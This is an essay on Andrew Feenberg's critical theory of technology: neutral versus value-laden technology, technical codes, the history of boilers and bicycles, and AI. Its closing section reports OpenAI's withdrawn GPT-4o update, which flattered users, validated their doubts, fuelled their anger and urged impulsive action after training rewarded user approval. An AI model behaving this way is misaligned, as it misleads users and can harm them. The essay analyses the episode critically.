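# Andrew Feenberg on whether technology is neutral or inevitable, and what his argument implies for AI

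## The two views Feenberg rejects: technology as a neutral tool and as fate

Andrew Feenberg, born in New York in 1943, is a philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at Simon Fraser University in Canada. His doctoral supervisor was Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School (a circle of German social theorists who reworked Marx). Feenberg took part in the May 1968 uprising of students and workers in Paris, and Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, connects that experience with his lasting conviction that people can transform capitalist society. He published the first full statement of his theory, *Critical Theory of Technology*, in 1991. He has since developed it into what he calls critical constructivism, which he discusses in his essay *Critical Constructivism*.

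Feenberg's theory starts from two questions: whether technology carries values of its own or only those of its users, and whether people can decide how it develops. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, Feenberg (2003) combined the possible answers into four positions.

| | Autonomous: technology develops by laws of its own | Humanly controlled: people can decide its next step |
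|---|---|---|
| **Neutral:** means and ends are separate | Technological determinism (for example, modernization theory) | Instrumental theory (for example, the liberal belief in progress) |
| **Value-laden:** to choose the means is already to choose some of the ends | Substantive theory (Heidegger, Ellul) | Critical theory of technology (Feenberg) |

Technology is "autonomous" in Feenberg's sense if the people who invent it follow a course they did not choose and cannot alter. "Value-laden" is harder to picture, because taking a machine apart will not reveal a purpose inside. Feenberg's analogy is a 1,000-yen note, which is money even though no scientific study will find what makes it so.

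Determinists and instrumental theorists agree that technology serves needs people already have, but they disagree about whether people control it. Determinists hold that the car extends the feet and the computer extends the brain, and that society has to adapt as knowledge advances. Substantive theorists reject the premise that the other two groups share. Feenberg explains their view by asking whether technology is more like money, which a person can spend on almost any way of life, or more like a religion, which commits the believer to a particular one. Substantive theorists answer that it is like a religion, except that it commits people to a way of life whether or not they believe in it.

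Feenberg holds that technology has values built into it and that people can still control it. These claims seem contradictory at first, but he argues that substantive theorists have named only the most general values, efficiency and power, which come with any device. He compares efficiency to a picture frame. Every picture in a museum has one, but nobody hung the picture for the sake of its frame. Weapons and medicines can both be efficient, as can propaganda and education, so a society still makes a significant choice when it pursues one rather than the other.

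Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, objects to sorting thinkers into camps, chiefly instrumentalists and determinists. He points out that many determinists also hold technology to be value-neutral, so value-neutrality doesn't separate the two camps. Feenberg's table avoids this problem because it treats values and control as separate questions. Swer also worries that readers who know a philosopher's label in advance will find in the work only what the label led them to expect. This objection does apply to Feenberg, and it comes up again with Heidegger.

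### Four meanings of "neutral"

Instrumental theory is the common-sense view, and Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology*, also calls it the dominant view of modern governments. He finds four separate claims inside the word "neutral":

1. Technology is indifferent to ends. A tool has no preference among the purposes it can serve. The American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" expresses the idea.
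2. It is indifferent to politics. A hammer or a steam turbine is as useful under socialism as under capitalism. Laws and religions travel badly, because they depend so heavily on the societies they come from, whereas only cost seems to hold back the transfer of a machine.
3. It embodies universal rational truth. Technology rests on propositions about cause and effect, and if these are true they are true everywhere. What works in one society should work just as well in another.
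4. It answers to one standard of efficiency. An economist can compare the productivity of labour across countries, eras and civilizations with the same yardstick.

These claims are not equally strong. Steel melts at the same temperature in Moscow and Detroit, so a given machine will run in both cities, but that doesn't mean engineers in both cities would have built it.

Together, the four claims imply that every environmental, ethical or religious goal must be traded off against efficiency. If efficiency is the only standard that belongs to technology, then engineers who follow it have already found the best design, and a community that wants cleaner air must ask them for a worse one. Feenberg states the resulting rule as "You cannot optimize two variables." He uses reproductive medicine as an example. Someone might think contraception and test-tube babies neutral in themselves and still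 renounce them out of respect for the sacredness of life. That refusal limits the use of the technology but leaves its design unchanged. This reasoning assumes that there is a single most efficient design, and Feenberg himself denies that there usually is one.

### What substantive theory gets right

The French social theorist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for the pursuit of maximum efficiency in general, machines included. He argued that technique had "become autonomous" and was the defining feature of every modern society, whatever its political ideology.

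The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that in a technological age, things appear to people as "standing reserve", meaning stock to be ordered up and used. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg recounts Heidegger's contrast between a Greek craftsman making a chalice and a modern dam on the Rhine. The craftsman works with his material and brings out something already in it, while the dam's builders treat the river as a supply of power to fit into a plan. Heidegger thought that people come to regard themselves in the same way. As evidence, Feenberg pointed his Japanese audience to American bookstores, which stock the equivalent of operating manuals for love, sex, eating and raising children.

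Critics often dismiss this view as crediting machines with magical powers, but Feenberg thinks its basic claims are "all too believable" and supports them with the example of fast food. The family dinner used to reaffirm the unity of the family every evening. Fast food replaces that dinner, and the family has no comparable occasion for the ritual. (Feenberg says that fast food and the decline of the traditional family go together, not that one causes the other.) An instrumental theorist will reply that a well-prepared hamburger is a nourishing meal without needless social complications. But anyone who says this already assumes that eating is a matter of taking in calories, with everything else secondary, and so judges the old way of life by a standard that belongs to the new one. People chose a convenient meal and, without noticing, also chose a different idea of what dinner is for.

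### Take it or leave it

Substantive theory has the stronger case so far, but Feenberg objects that both theories leave people with a "take it or leave it" choice. If technology is neutral, people can debate only how widely to apply it, not its design. If technology is the vehicle of a culture of domination, people can either follow it into dystopia or retreat to a simpler life. Under either theory, people cannot change technology itself.

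This explains, he thinks, why so many critics propose to confine technology and so few propose to redesign it. Jürgen Habermas, a later Frankfurt School philosopher, wanted to keep democratic debate from being handed over to experts. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann proposed a growing craft sector alongside an automated industrial core. Feenberg gives four reasons to doubt that such moral boundaries will work. First, critics who concentrate on technology's proper place tend to stop asking what it could become. Second, they cannot agree on whether to draw the boundary around childbirth, the family, politics or something else. Efficiency is the only value modern societies still agree on, and it is the value the boundary is supposed to keep out. Third, critics who set spiritual values against technology concede that a technically rational society could never serve those values, and when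 principle conflicts with practicality, practicality regularly wins. Fourth, drawing a boundary around something is itself a technical act, as when a Japanese gardener plants around a wild tree to bring out its beauty. A person who returns to the family religion because an over-mechanized life needs meaning is using religion as a device, and may find it hard to believe in.

The Amish are an awkward case for this argument. Iain Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, describes how they live with a new device, sometimes for years, before deciding whether it will build solidarity or pull people apart. They have accepted electric barbecues and refused cars. Some leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls will not interrupt conversation at home. These limits hold, but in a small community whose members already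 agree about what they want to protect, and Feenberg says large modern societies lack that agreement. Thomson also notes that the Amish devise remarkable technologies of their own to fit their limits, which is closer to redesigning technology than to keeping it out. The case shows that selective adoption is possible, but it offers less support for attempting it across a whole country.

### Japan and the Soviet Union as tests

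Countries have tried to use Western technology to serve a different culture, and Feenberg treats two of these attempts as serious.

Japan and the Soviet Union both imported Western technology as though it were a neutral tool. In the late nineteenth century the Japanese government imported and manufactured it on a vast scale to keep the country independent, under the slogan *wakon yosai*, which meant that Western means would serve Eastern goals. By 1933 the novelist Tanizaki was wondering what technology the Orient might have invented if left to itself, and in the 1940s some of Japan's most sophisticated writers and philosophers took up the project of "overcoming" European modernity. Feenberg reports that they proposed no concrete alternative and gave no sign that a Japanese victory would have produced an original kind of modern society. The Soviet leaders looked to the future rather than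 the past, and Lenin defined communism as "electrification plus soviets". They tightly controlled contact with the capitalist world, hoping to protect a new culture while it grew, but by 1991 the government had given up and was asking the West for help.

Feenberg admits that these failures do not entirely refute instrumental theory. Its defenders can say that ordinary citizens chose living well now over tradition or a promised future, and that technology spread because it is a very good instrument for getting what people want. But Feenberg argues that this defense turns instrumental theory into its rival. A neutral instrument should serve a plurality of ends. If all societies that adopt it and let their citizens choose become Western, that plurality is gone, and instrumental theorists foresee the same outcome as Ellul, differing only in that they like it better.

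Two cases are not enough to support that conclusion. Neutrality is a claim about what technology *could* serve, and people in many countries may want similar things from it. A shared liking for refrigerators would produce convergence even if refrigerators were neutral. The theories also differ in their predictions, not only in attitude. An instrumental theorist expects a society that wants different things to get a different result from the same machines, and a substantive theorist does not.

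Feenberg's fast-food example gives him a better answer: using the machines changes what people want, so the citizens' preference is partly a product of the technology and is not good evidence that the technology is neutral. But this is a causal claim, and neither case isolates the cause. Both governments were authoritarian and in a hurry to catch up with stronger powers, and Japan's experiment ended in military defeat. Feenberg himself favours a third explanation, that the two states failed because they adopted authoritarian industrial methods along with the machines. If the two histories fit all three theories, they cannot show which is right. They do give a government reason to doubt that it can import machinery wholesale and keep its culture unchanged.

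It is also unclear how much difference would count as success. In the 2003 lecture Feenberg said that Japan's distinctiveness was still "in dispute", and that the contest between instrumental theory and determinism depended on it. By his own account, then, one of his two cases was still unresolved twelve years after he had used it. Elsewhere he offers a rough standard, which is that cultural difference no longer matters if all that remains of it is a preference for sushi over hamburgers. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much more difference would be enough. He also left the largest test, China, unfinished in 1991, when he discussed it only in a parenthesis doubting that its cultural isolation could survive growing trade with the West.

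### Was Heidegger a fatalist?

The charge that both theories make technology a destiny depends on a reading of Heidegger that specialists have contested. In a 1991 note, Feenberg defended calling Heidegger "fatalistic" by asking how else one should describe a philosopher who says that the most we can do is prepare ourselves to expect a god.

Thomson replies that Feenberg, following Marcuse, exaggerates Heidegger's fatalism. Heidegger used "enframing" to mean the technological way of understanding things, in which everything shows up as a resource to optimize. Thomson grants that Heidegger called enframing our destiny, but argues that a destiny in this sense is a historical inheritance and need not be a permanent fate. Heidegger hoped for a new beginning in which people would stop seeing the world this way. In the meantime he recommended *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", which means using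 technical devices while staying free enough of them to let them go at any time. Thomson gives the Amish as an example of what this might look like in practice. He considers it polemical that Feenberg at one point rendered *Gelassenheit* as resignation and passivity.

Thomson also concedes that Heidegger thought human beings could not guide the direction in which technology is taking them. Heidegger held that no commission of statesmen or scientists could "brake or direct" history in the atomic age, and that the urge to master technology was part of the problem. Thomson adds that Heidegger's excessively dim view of democracy left little room for a democratic technology in any case.

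He continues the defence in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), arguing that humanity does not directly control the development of technology, but that Heidegger offers no "alibi for inaction". He says people should address the problems they can, and also ask why each alarm produces the same demand for an immediate fix. He attributes that demand to the habit of treating everything as a resource to optimize, which he argues will keep producing new alarms. One of his examples is the open letter of March 2023 in which nearly 35,000 people called for a pause in AI development, without effect. He sees little confidence that humanity could suspend such development even if it broadly agreed to.

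Yet he doubts that the "singularity", the sudden emergence of a machine intelligence far beyond the human, is inevitable, because the prediction depends on the assumption that human consciousness is merely a product of the number and speed of connections in the brain. This objection does not undermine the forecast about machine capability, since a machine might surpass people at most intellectual work without being conscious.

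Feenberg answered Thomson twice. In *Constructivism and technology critique*, Feenberg (2000) held that Heidegger's work remains "clouded by nostalgia" despite what his followers say, and that its useful part is a fragmentary opening toward the study of everyday technical practice. The other reply, *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, accepts several of Thomson's points but not the main one. Thomson separates Heidegger's judgments about particular technologies from his deeper account of how things appear to us, and admits that some of the judgments were poor. Feenberg argues that the poor judgments follow from the deeper account. He had complained in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that, at Heidegger's level of abstraction, electricity and atom bombs are expressions of the same enframing, so the theory offers no guidance to anyone who wants more electricity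 and no atom bombs.

Others have not settled the matter. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Thomson's 2005 book, *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, agrees with Thomson that Heidegger did not call for a "quietist retreat", but allows that Heidegger's thinking may not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes. Li and Hu (2025) judge that the long debate between Heidegger's defenders and philosophers who study particular technologies has yielded "scant results".

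Feenberg and Thomson are closer than their tone suggests, though, on where Heidegger belongs in Feenberg's table. Heidegger expected the technological age to end and advised people on how to live in it, so "fatalist" is too strong a word for him. But the only test for Feenberg's "autonomous" column is whether a thinker denies that people are free to decide how technology develops, and Thomson's concession puts Heidegger there. They still disagree about whether changing our relation to technology can substitute for changing the technology itself. Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental action has shown that it can't, because a new attitude to a river doesn't remove the dam.

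## How social choices enter technical design

If people can change technology itself, they must have a choice at some point in the making of a machine. To find that point, Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, divides technological determinism into two claims. The first is that technical progress follows a single fixed path from less to more advanced devices. The second is that society must adapt its institutions to whatever its technology requires. Together they imply that there is only one way to be modern, and that poorer countries can see their own future in richer ones.

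The single-track claim is that technology improves and that it must pass through one series of stages to do so. Feenberg disputes only the second part, because a technology could reach a higher level by several routes.

### Bicycles and refrigerators

Feenberg's evidence comes from the social construction of technology, a school of research that explains designs by the groups that competed to shape them. Its central idea, underdetermination, is that technical criteria alone leave more than one workable design open. One reason is that most problems have more workable solutions than anyone needs. The other is that people often redefine a problem while solving it. Feenberg considers the second reason more conclusive but harder to grasp.

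Feenberg illustrates this with a history of the bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Early sportsmen rode a machine with a high front wheel, which was then necessary for speed but made the rider unstable. People who wanted transport preferred two wheels of equal size, which were safer but less exciting. Which design was better depended on what the bicycle was for, so engineering alone could not settle it. The two competed for years before the "safety" bicycle won. Because every later improvement went to the winner, the high-wheeler now looks like an early stage of the modern bicycle rather than the rival it was.

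A determinist might reply that the safety bicycle won because it had more room for improvement. We can't tell from the history, since nobody went on improving the high-wheeler. In a 2023 interview, McCarthy and Feenberg discuss a case that is harder to explain this way. Gas and electric refrigerators seemed about equally good at first, with some advantages for gas, but the electrical industry was more concentrated and had more political influence, and developers built new subdivisions without gas lines.

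### Children in the factories

The claim that society must adapt to technology appears mostly in politics, where people use it to argue that a reform would be ruinous. Feenberg's example is the English dispute over child labour and the length of the working day. Factory owners and economists said that industry required both children and long hours, and that regulation would raise prices. One member of parliament called regulation "a false principle of humanity" that was certain to defeat itself. According to Chopra's *Environmental 'Luddism' and Feenberg Contra Technological Determinism*, the speech comes from the debate on the Factories Act of 1844.

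The regulators won, and industry survived. By Feenberg's account, employers got more work out of each hour. Children became pupils instead of workers and later entered the labour market with more skill and discipline, and engineers began to design machines for workers who had both. Nobody now proposes bringing back child labour to fight inflation.

Feenberg cites the parliamentary record for the speeches but gives no source for what happened to the economy afterwards. He also remarks that the faster pace of work was incompatible with the old conditions "in any case". A determinist could therefore argue that the machines had already made child workers unsuitable and the law merely followed. Even so, the owners were wrong about what their machines required. The case is better evidence that people make false claims about technical necessity than that no technical necessities exist.

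Feenberg concludes from this that, although more of one thing means less of another in buying and selling, a good designer can sometimes provide more of both. This is his answer to the rule that nobody can optimize two variables at once. He suggests elsewhere that the electric car combines what commuters want with what environmentalists want. He admits that meeting a new demand costs money at first and, if done clumsily, reduces efficiency until someone finds a better design. He says someone usually does, but he supports this with a few reforms that succeeded and doesn't examine any that failed.

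### Boilers and the technical code

Once a social choice is settled, engineers write it into their specifications and it stops looking like a choice. Feenberg calls the result a technical code, a social requirement written into a design as if it were purely technical.

Feenberg's main example is the steamboat boiler. He reports that explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people in the United States between 1816 and 1852. Passengers kept travelling in growing numbers, which ship owners took as a sign of confidence, and the owners protested that safer designs would cost too much. Politicians won votes by demanding safety. In 1852 the government imposed rules, and the accident rate fell dramatically. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a boiler wall will bear, but the thickness of the wall came to depend also on a decision they could not calculate, about how many deaths were too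 many.

Once a code requires thicker boiler walls, people treat them as part of what a boiler is and no longer count them as a cost of safety. An owner who saves money by violating the code commits a crime. Feenberg therefore distrusts general claims about the cost of regulation. Economists who calculate this cost often have to guess the monetary value of a day's trout fishing or an asthma attack. He thinks these estimates can help a government set priorities during a transition, but don't account for how new designs later change the problem.

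The history of boiler regulation is more complicated than Feenberg suggests. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that Congress had already passed a weak boiler law in 1838. Owners paid the inspectors, who had no criteria to apply, and the law had no measurable effect. The 1852 law, which required pressure tests, safety valves and licensed engineers, did work, but steamboats on the western rivers had already been getting safer for decades. The table gives Langlois and colleagues' estimates of boiler explosions per billion person-miles, with their projection of the rate without the 1852 law.

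| Year | Actual | Projected without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 80 | |
| 1852 | 8 | |
| 1853 | 2 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2 | 4 |

They attribute the long decline to many small improvements by craftsmen, to changes in how people owned and ran the boats, and to research. The federal government paid for some of that research in the 1830s, when investigators blew up test boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia.

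These figures weaken one of Feenberg's arguments. He reasons that legislation would hardly have been necessary if technical progress alone led to safe boilers, but technical progress was already making boilers safer, only more slowly. His larger point still holds, because passengers in 1853 faced a lower rate of explosions than the earlier trend would have reached by 1860, and this happened because Congress had changed which boilers were acceptable. He also compresses the timescale by saying that the struggle culminated in the uniform codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. According to Design World, the society published its first Boiler Code in 1914, after a 1905 explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people.

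### How efficient choices favour those in control

In a note to the 1992 essay, Feenberg says that technical codes express the standpoint of the dominant social groups. The boiler code is an odd example of this, since politicians imposed it over ship owners' protests. He needs two further concepts to explain why codes more often favour the people in charge.

Formal bias is bias that comes from how a rational system is designed or where it is applied, with no prejudice or error in its parts. Kirkpatrick explains that Feenberg divides it into two kinds. With constitutive bias, the unfairness is in the design, as when a city builds pavements too narrow for wheelchairs without anyone meaning to harm wheelchair users. With implementation bias, a design that is fair in one setting produces unfair results in another.

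Operational autonomy is managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Feenberg develops the idea from Marx's remarks on cooperation. People produce more when they work together in large groups, but someone has to coordinate them, and in a capitalist firm the coordinator also chooses the machines. The firm has only legal obligations to its workers and neighbours, so its managers can choose machines based on efficiency alone.

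The choice still favours the managers because of the conditions in which they make it. Workers on a fixed wage have no stake in the firm's success, so to get the work done, managers look for machines that set the pace and need little skill to operate. The assembly line does both, and raises output by increasing control. It also takes knowledge of the process away from the workers, so they are less able to run the factory themselves and the managers remain free to choose the next machine in the same way.

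Each step in this process is rational and requires no malicious engineer. But Feenberg argues that workers in an economy of cooperatives would not see the assembly line as an advance, because they would discipline themselves and have no use for a machine that did it for them. They would look for other ways to raise productivity. He offers this as a thought experiment and does not compare the output of real cooperatives with that of ordinary firms, but it shows that a claim about efficiency is incomplete without specifying the social arrangement in which the machine will run.

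### Why Soviet factories resembled capitalist ones

Feenberg himself states the hardest problem for this theory. He holds three propositions that seem to conflict:

1. Technology does not follow a determined course, because social groups shape it.
2. Under both capitalism and communism, technology developed in ways that kept managers in power.
3. Engineers and managers generally choose on rational grounds, using criteria of efficiency and the knowledge of their disciplines.

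A determinist can easily explain the second and third propositions by giving up the first and saying that rational people in both systems reached the same design because only one was possible. Marxists have usually given up the third instead and blamed the irrationality of capitalists or Soviet bureaucrats. Feenberg wants to keep all three propositions.

Feenberg argues that the machines and management methods the Soviets imported from the West contained a solution to the capitalist problem of controlling workers with no stake in the firm, and that the Soviets never developed an independent technology to replace them. Soviet engineers could therefore choose rationally among the designs and textbooks they had and still reproduce capitalist control, because the effects of that original social problem spread with the machinery.

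This answer removes the contradiction, because if Soviet planners copied these designs, the similarity is no evidence that only one design was possible. But it does not explain why they copied them, or kept them for decades when they could have changed them. The obvious explanation is that they also ran their factories from above, so machines that enforced discipline suited them too. Feenberg came close to saying this in 1992, when he attributed the same technological rationality to every industrial society "managed from above".

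If that is the reason, however, the underlying cause is hierarchy, not capitalism in particular, and a determinist will ask whether large-scale industry can do without hierarchy. Feenberg describes two alternatives, in which workers select their own coordinators or skilled staff keep a formal right to advise their coordinators, as teachers traditionally did in schools. He gives no example of an industrial economy that used either. So he has shown that convergence is consistent with a free choice among designs, but not that the Soviet Union had a workable alternative.

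### Two aspects of one object

Feenberg argues that a choice can be both rational and social because every technical object has a causal aspect and a cultural one. The causal aspect is what the object does as a controlled part of nature. The cultural aspect is its place in a way of life, including the meanings and rules that determine what it should be like.

Feenberg uses lumber as an example. Workers cut down a tree, which separates it from its surroundings, and strip off the branches and bark, which reduces it to its useful part. Although this work looks purely technical, loggers choose certain trees and sawmills cut boards to a certain width and thickness because builders and building law already require them. Chairs were likewise made to fit the people who used them, so a historian can work out how tall people used to be from the height of their chairs.

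Feenberg originally called the two aspects primary and secondary instrumentalization. Many readers took these to be successive steps, in which engineers first make a neutral device and society then gives it a meaning. That is very nearly the instrumental theory he rejects. Feenberg accepts part of the blame, because his early work said that capitalism eliminated the secondary kind, which implied that the primary kind could exist without it. He now says that capitalism replaces many traditional meanings with new ones. He tried to correct the misreading in 2002, without success, and in his 2017 book *Technosystem* he replaced the terms with "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization". The confusion persisted. In 2020, Kirkpatrick still used the old terms and described the primary kind as a "historically continuous sub-stratum".

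### What social constructivism leaves out

Feenberg takes from social constructivism the idea of underdetermination and the practice of asking which groups took part in a design. He complains that social constructivists say too little about why some groups have much more influence than others.

He directs this partly at actor-network theory, a related approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Its followers explain an actor's power by the number of allies, human and nonhuman, the actor enlists. Feenberg finds this convincing up to a point, but thinks it fails for capitalism, a structure that affects people's access to power before they enlist anyone. Marx did not need greed to explain how capitalists behaved, because competition would have ruined an owner who behaved differently. A researcher who records only what the participants in a dispute did will miss both that pressure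 and the people who never got into the dispute.

Feenberg gives a historical reason for the omission in the 2023 interview with him and McCarthy. Bijker and his colleagues had been interested in contesting nuclear weapons and pollution, but in the early 1980s they took what Bijker called an "academic detour", setting Marxism aside and building a discipline of case studies that universities would accept. Feenberg thinks they still meant to undermine the authority of technical experts, and that environmental problems have since made it necessary to study business interests again.

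### Kirkpatrick's and Susen's objections

Kirkpatrick agrees that technology is biased but thinks formal bias covers too few cases. As he reads Feenberg, a design is formally biased only if its designers had neutral intentions and the result increases some group's operational autonomy. He describes designs that fail one or both tests. In nineteenth-century print works, unions and managers agreed to keep some machinery needlessly heavy, and since women were barred from handling heavy machines, the better-paid jobs stayed with men. The "mosquito", a device used in Britain to stop teenagers gathering outside shops, emits an unpleasant sound that only people under about 18 can hear. Its designers were targeting teenagers, and it drives them out of a public place while giving shopkeepers little real power. Kirkpatrick calls this kind of harm "operational heteronomy". He proposes that designers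 rule out some technologies because the people affected could not in principle agree to them.

The mosquito is a good counterexample to any claim that modern technology is *only* formally biased. It is a weaker objection to the concept of formal bias, which is meant to explain how designers who mean no harm can still disadvantage people. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg cites Kirkpatrick's book but answers his critics in general terms and does not discuss these cases.

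Kirkpatrick also doubts that many local struggles over technology will necessarily add up to the change of civilization Feenberg hopes for, and notes that the theory overlooks people who take no part in them. Feenberg has a partial reply to the first doubt. He argues that each new constraint on business reduces its operational autonomy a little, and that if this went far enough, the technical system would be democratic. But this gives no reason to expect that the process will go far. Susen (2020), in *No escape from the technosystem?*, observes that capitalism has been fairly good at absorbing demands for reform, often by turning them into sources of profit.

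More surprisingly, Susen charges that Feenberg is himself close to technological determinism. In *Technosystem*, Feenberg wrote that progress is "realized essentially through technosystem change", a term that covers markets and administrations as well as technologies. He also described workers' demands for safety as interventions in production technology. Susen replies that such struggles are also economic, cultural and political, and that technology is rarely an end in itself for the people who take part.

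He is right that Feenberg overstates the place of technology in politics, and the 1992 essay supports him, since Feenberg said there that technology was "not the key to the riddle of history". But someone can exaggerate how much depends on technology and still believe that people decide what it will be. Determinism is the view that technology shapes society without society shaping it in return, and Feenberg's list of propositions begins by denying this.

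Susen also accuses Feenberg of romanticizing "socialist technology", given that capitalist countries outperformed socialist ones in almost every advanced field during the Cold War. Feenberg can answer, from his account of Soviet copying, that a country that imported its factory designs did not test a socialist alternative. Susen anticipates the reply that real socialism has never existed, and he also suggests that a lack of democracy helped to hold Soviet technology back. That suggestion supports Feenberg's argument, but he still has no working example of the technology he has in mind.

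## Is AI a neutral tool?

Feenberg, who took part in the early development of online education, first published a chapter on computers and AI in 1991 and revised it for *Transforming Technology* (Feenberg, 2002). He says early writers on the subject were either optimists, who expected computers to abolish routine work and make industry democratic, or pessimists, who expected mass unemployment and universal surveillance. He thinks computers lend themselves to both outcomes, and that they can "evolve into very different technologies" depending on the strategy behind their development. This goes further than the instrumental theory, which holds that technology is a neutral tool with good and bad uses. Feenberg uses the term ambivalence to mean that the design of a technology is open as well as its use.

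### Control or communication

A computer executes a plan that someone outside it has written. Feenberg notices that a hierarchical firm works similarly, with managers who plan and workers who execute, and he asks whether computers must therefore strengthen whoever is already in charge. He thinks not, because computers also let people talk to each other, which can help them organize.

Feenberg's best evidence is Minitel, a French network that preceded the public Internet. In the early 1980s the telephone company distributed six million terminals so that citizens could look up information. The planners put human communication far down their list of functions, and the hardware and software made it awkward. Hackers opened the network to messages anyway, and messaging soon became one of its main uses. The original design favoured looking up information and hindered messaging, so users had to alter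 the network to suit their purpose. This counts against neutrality, although a neutralist could also cite Minitel as a case of people using a device built for one purpose for another.

Employers faced a similar choice. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied computerized workplaces in the 1980s, distinguished between automating a job, which replaces skilled workers with unskilled ones, and "informating" it, which gives workers the information the system produces and the skill to act on it. Feenberg also cites Larry Hirschhorn's account of an automated pulp factory, where machines handled routine operation and operators dealt with unforeseen problems. Zuboff and Hirschhorn both concluded that designs that keep workers ignorant waste much of what computers can do. But in 1984 Harley Shaiken reviewed a generation of automation in American industry and found that managers had used it to extend their own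 power.

Feenberg sums up with two principles, that new technology can generally preserve the existing hierarchy and that it can often undermine that hierarchy. Both are probably true, but together they fit any outcome, so they don't help anyone predict what a particular technology will do.

### What Feenberg has said about AI

Feenberg distinguishes three meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first is a kind of program, which has had real achievements such as analysing medical laboratory tests, and he saw no reason for progress there to slow. The second is a branch of psychology that uses the computer as a model of the mind. The third, his main target, is an ideological movement that invites people to think of themselves as machines. He fears that people who see themselves as information processors will find it natural to be working parts in a system that others control.

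Feenberg prefers the view of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who wrote about computer design in the 1980s. They compared an expert system, a program that applies rules to a specialized task, to a word processor. Like a word processor, an expert system helps a person do a job that the program itself does not understand. People communicate through the program, which does not itself communicate.

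Feenberg also attacks what he calls the myth of automatism, drawing on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who held that machines serve fantasies as well as practical needs. American cars of the 1950s, for example, had fins and heavy chrome bumpers that made them less practical as transport but more effective as symbols. Baudrillard thought automatic operation was a similar fantasy, because it made machines elaborate and fragile, whereas he saw real progress in machines that could respond to subtler instructions. Feenberg adds that the fantasy suits managers who would like a factory without troublesome workers.

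Feenberg accepts only part of Baudrillard's theory. He points out that carmakers in the 1950s pursued comfort clumsily, but engineers later achieved it with better seats and suspension, so a fantasy can lead to a workable design. The same might be true of automation. Feenberg answers that the dream of total control distorts technical development for political purposes. But a machine developed for political purposes can still work.

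Feenberg was blunter in a later short interview, *Philosophy of technology* (Feenberg and Carvalho, 2015). He says the main danger of AI is "believing all the hype", and complains that funders, chiefly the Pentagon, had spent billions of dollars on the "hopeless project" of making a machine that can think like a human.

This forecast has held up poorly. AI models now write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, which until recently only trained people could do. A machine that can do a programmer's work will change the programmer's job even if, as Feenberg could reply, reaching the right answer isn't the same as thinking the way people do.

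His criticism in the book also mostly addressed programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Most AI researchers at the time wrote such programs, while a minority worked on neural networks, which adjust themselves by trial and error. Feenberg reported in 2002 that neural networks had made far less progress than their supporters had promised, though he considered them closer to human thought than ordinary programs were. ChatGPT and its successors are neural networks, so applying his objections to them requires further argument.

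None of this decides whether AI is neutral. Feenberg's argument holds as long as several designs would work and something besides engineering selects among them, even if the machines perform well. In his chapter on online education he grants that universities could automate teaching, and he cites a 1997 forecast by the consultants Coopers & Lybrand that 25 packaged courses could handle 80 per cent of enrolment in core undergraduate subjects. He objects that administrators wanted this mainly to cut costs, and that it would redefine education by removing the exchange between teacher and student. The choice of whether to automate becomes more pressing as the software improves. The charge that automatism is a myth, however, does depend on how well fully automatic systems work. If they work well, the managers who want them are being realistic, and critics will have to object to the systems' purpose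 instead of their engineering.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Feenberg made these statements years before ChatGPT, but his concepts can be applied to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

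The flattery came from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several "reward signals", which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for its models), and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and decides how much each one counts.

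The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test measured flattery, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' unease and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the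 older version on Monday.

### A technical code or a mistake?

The model's flattery can reasonably be called a mistake, because OpenAI's principles already discouraged it and the company reversed the update almost at once. If a technical code shaped the model's behavior, that code differed from OpenAI's written principles.

But the mistake followed from a rule that OpenAI did apply. In trials, OpenAI judged a new version by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Using these measures assumes that a better model is one people like while using it. To an engineer this looks like measurement rather than a value judgment, which is typical of a technical code. OpenAI also gave this assumption more weight than its testers' judgment. A model that might help a malicious user could fail a safety test and miss its launch, but OpenAI had no formal rule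 for stopping a launch over a model's personality.

So the flattery was an error, but the preference for immediate approval behaved like a technical code. Marit de Jong and Robert Prey had already applied Feenberg's concept to recommender systems, the programs that suggest songs or videos. Their chapter in Cressman's *The Necessity of Critique* (2022) connects these systems with a "technical code of behaviorism", after the school of psychology that studies what people do rather than what they think. A click on a thumbs-up button is behaviour in this sense, and it doesn't record whether the user was still glad of the advice a month later.

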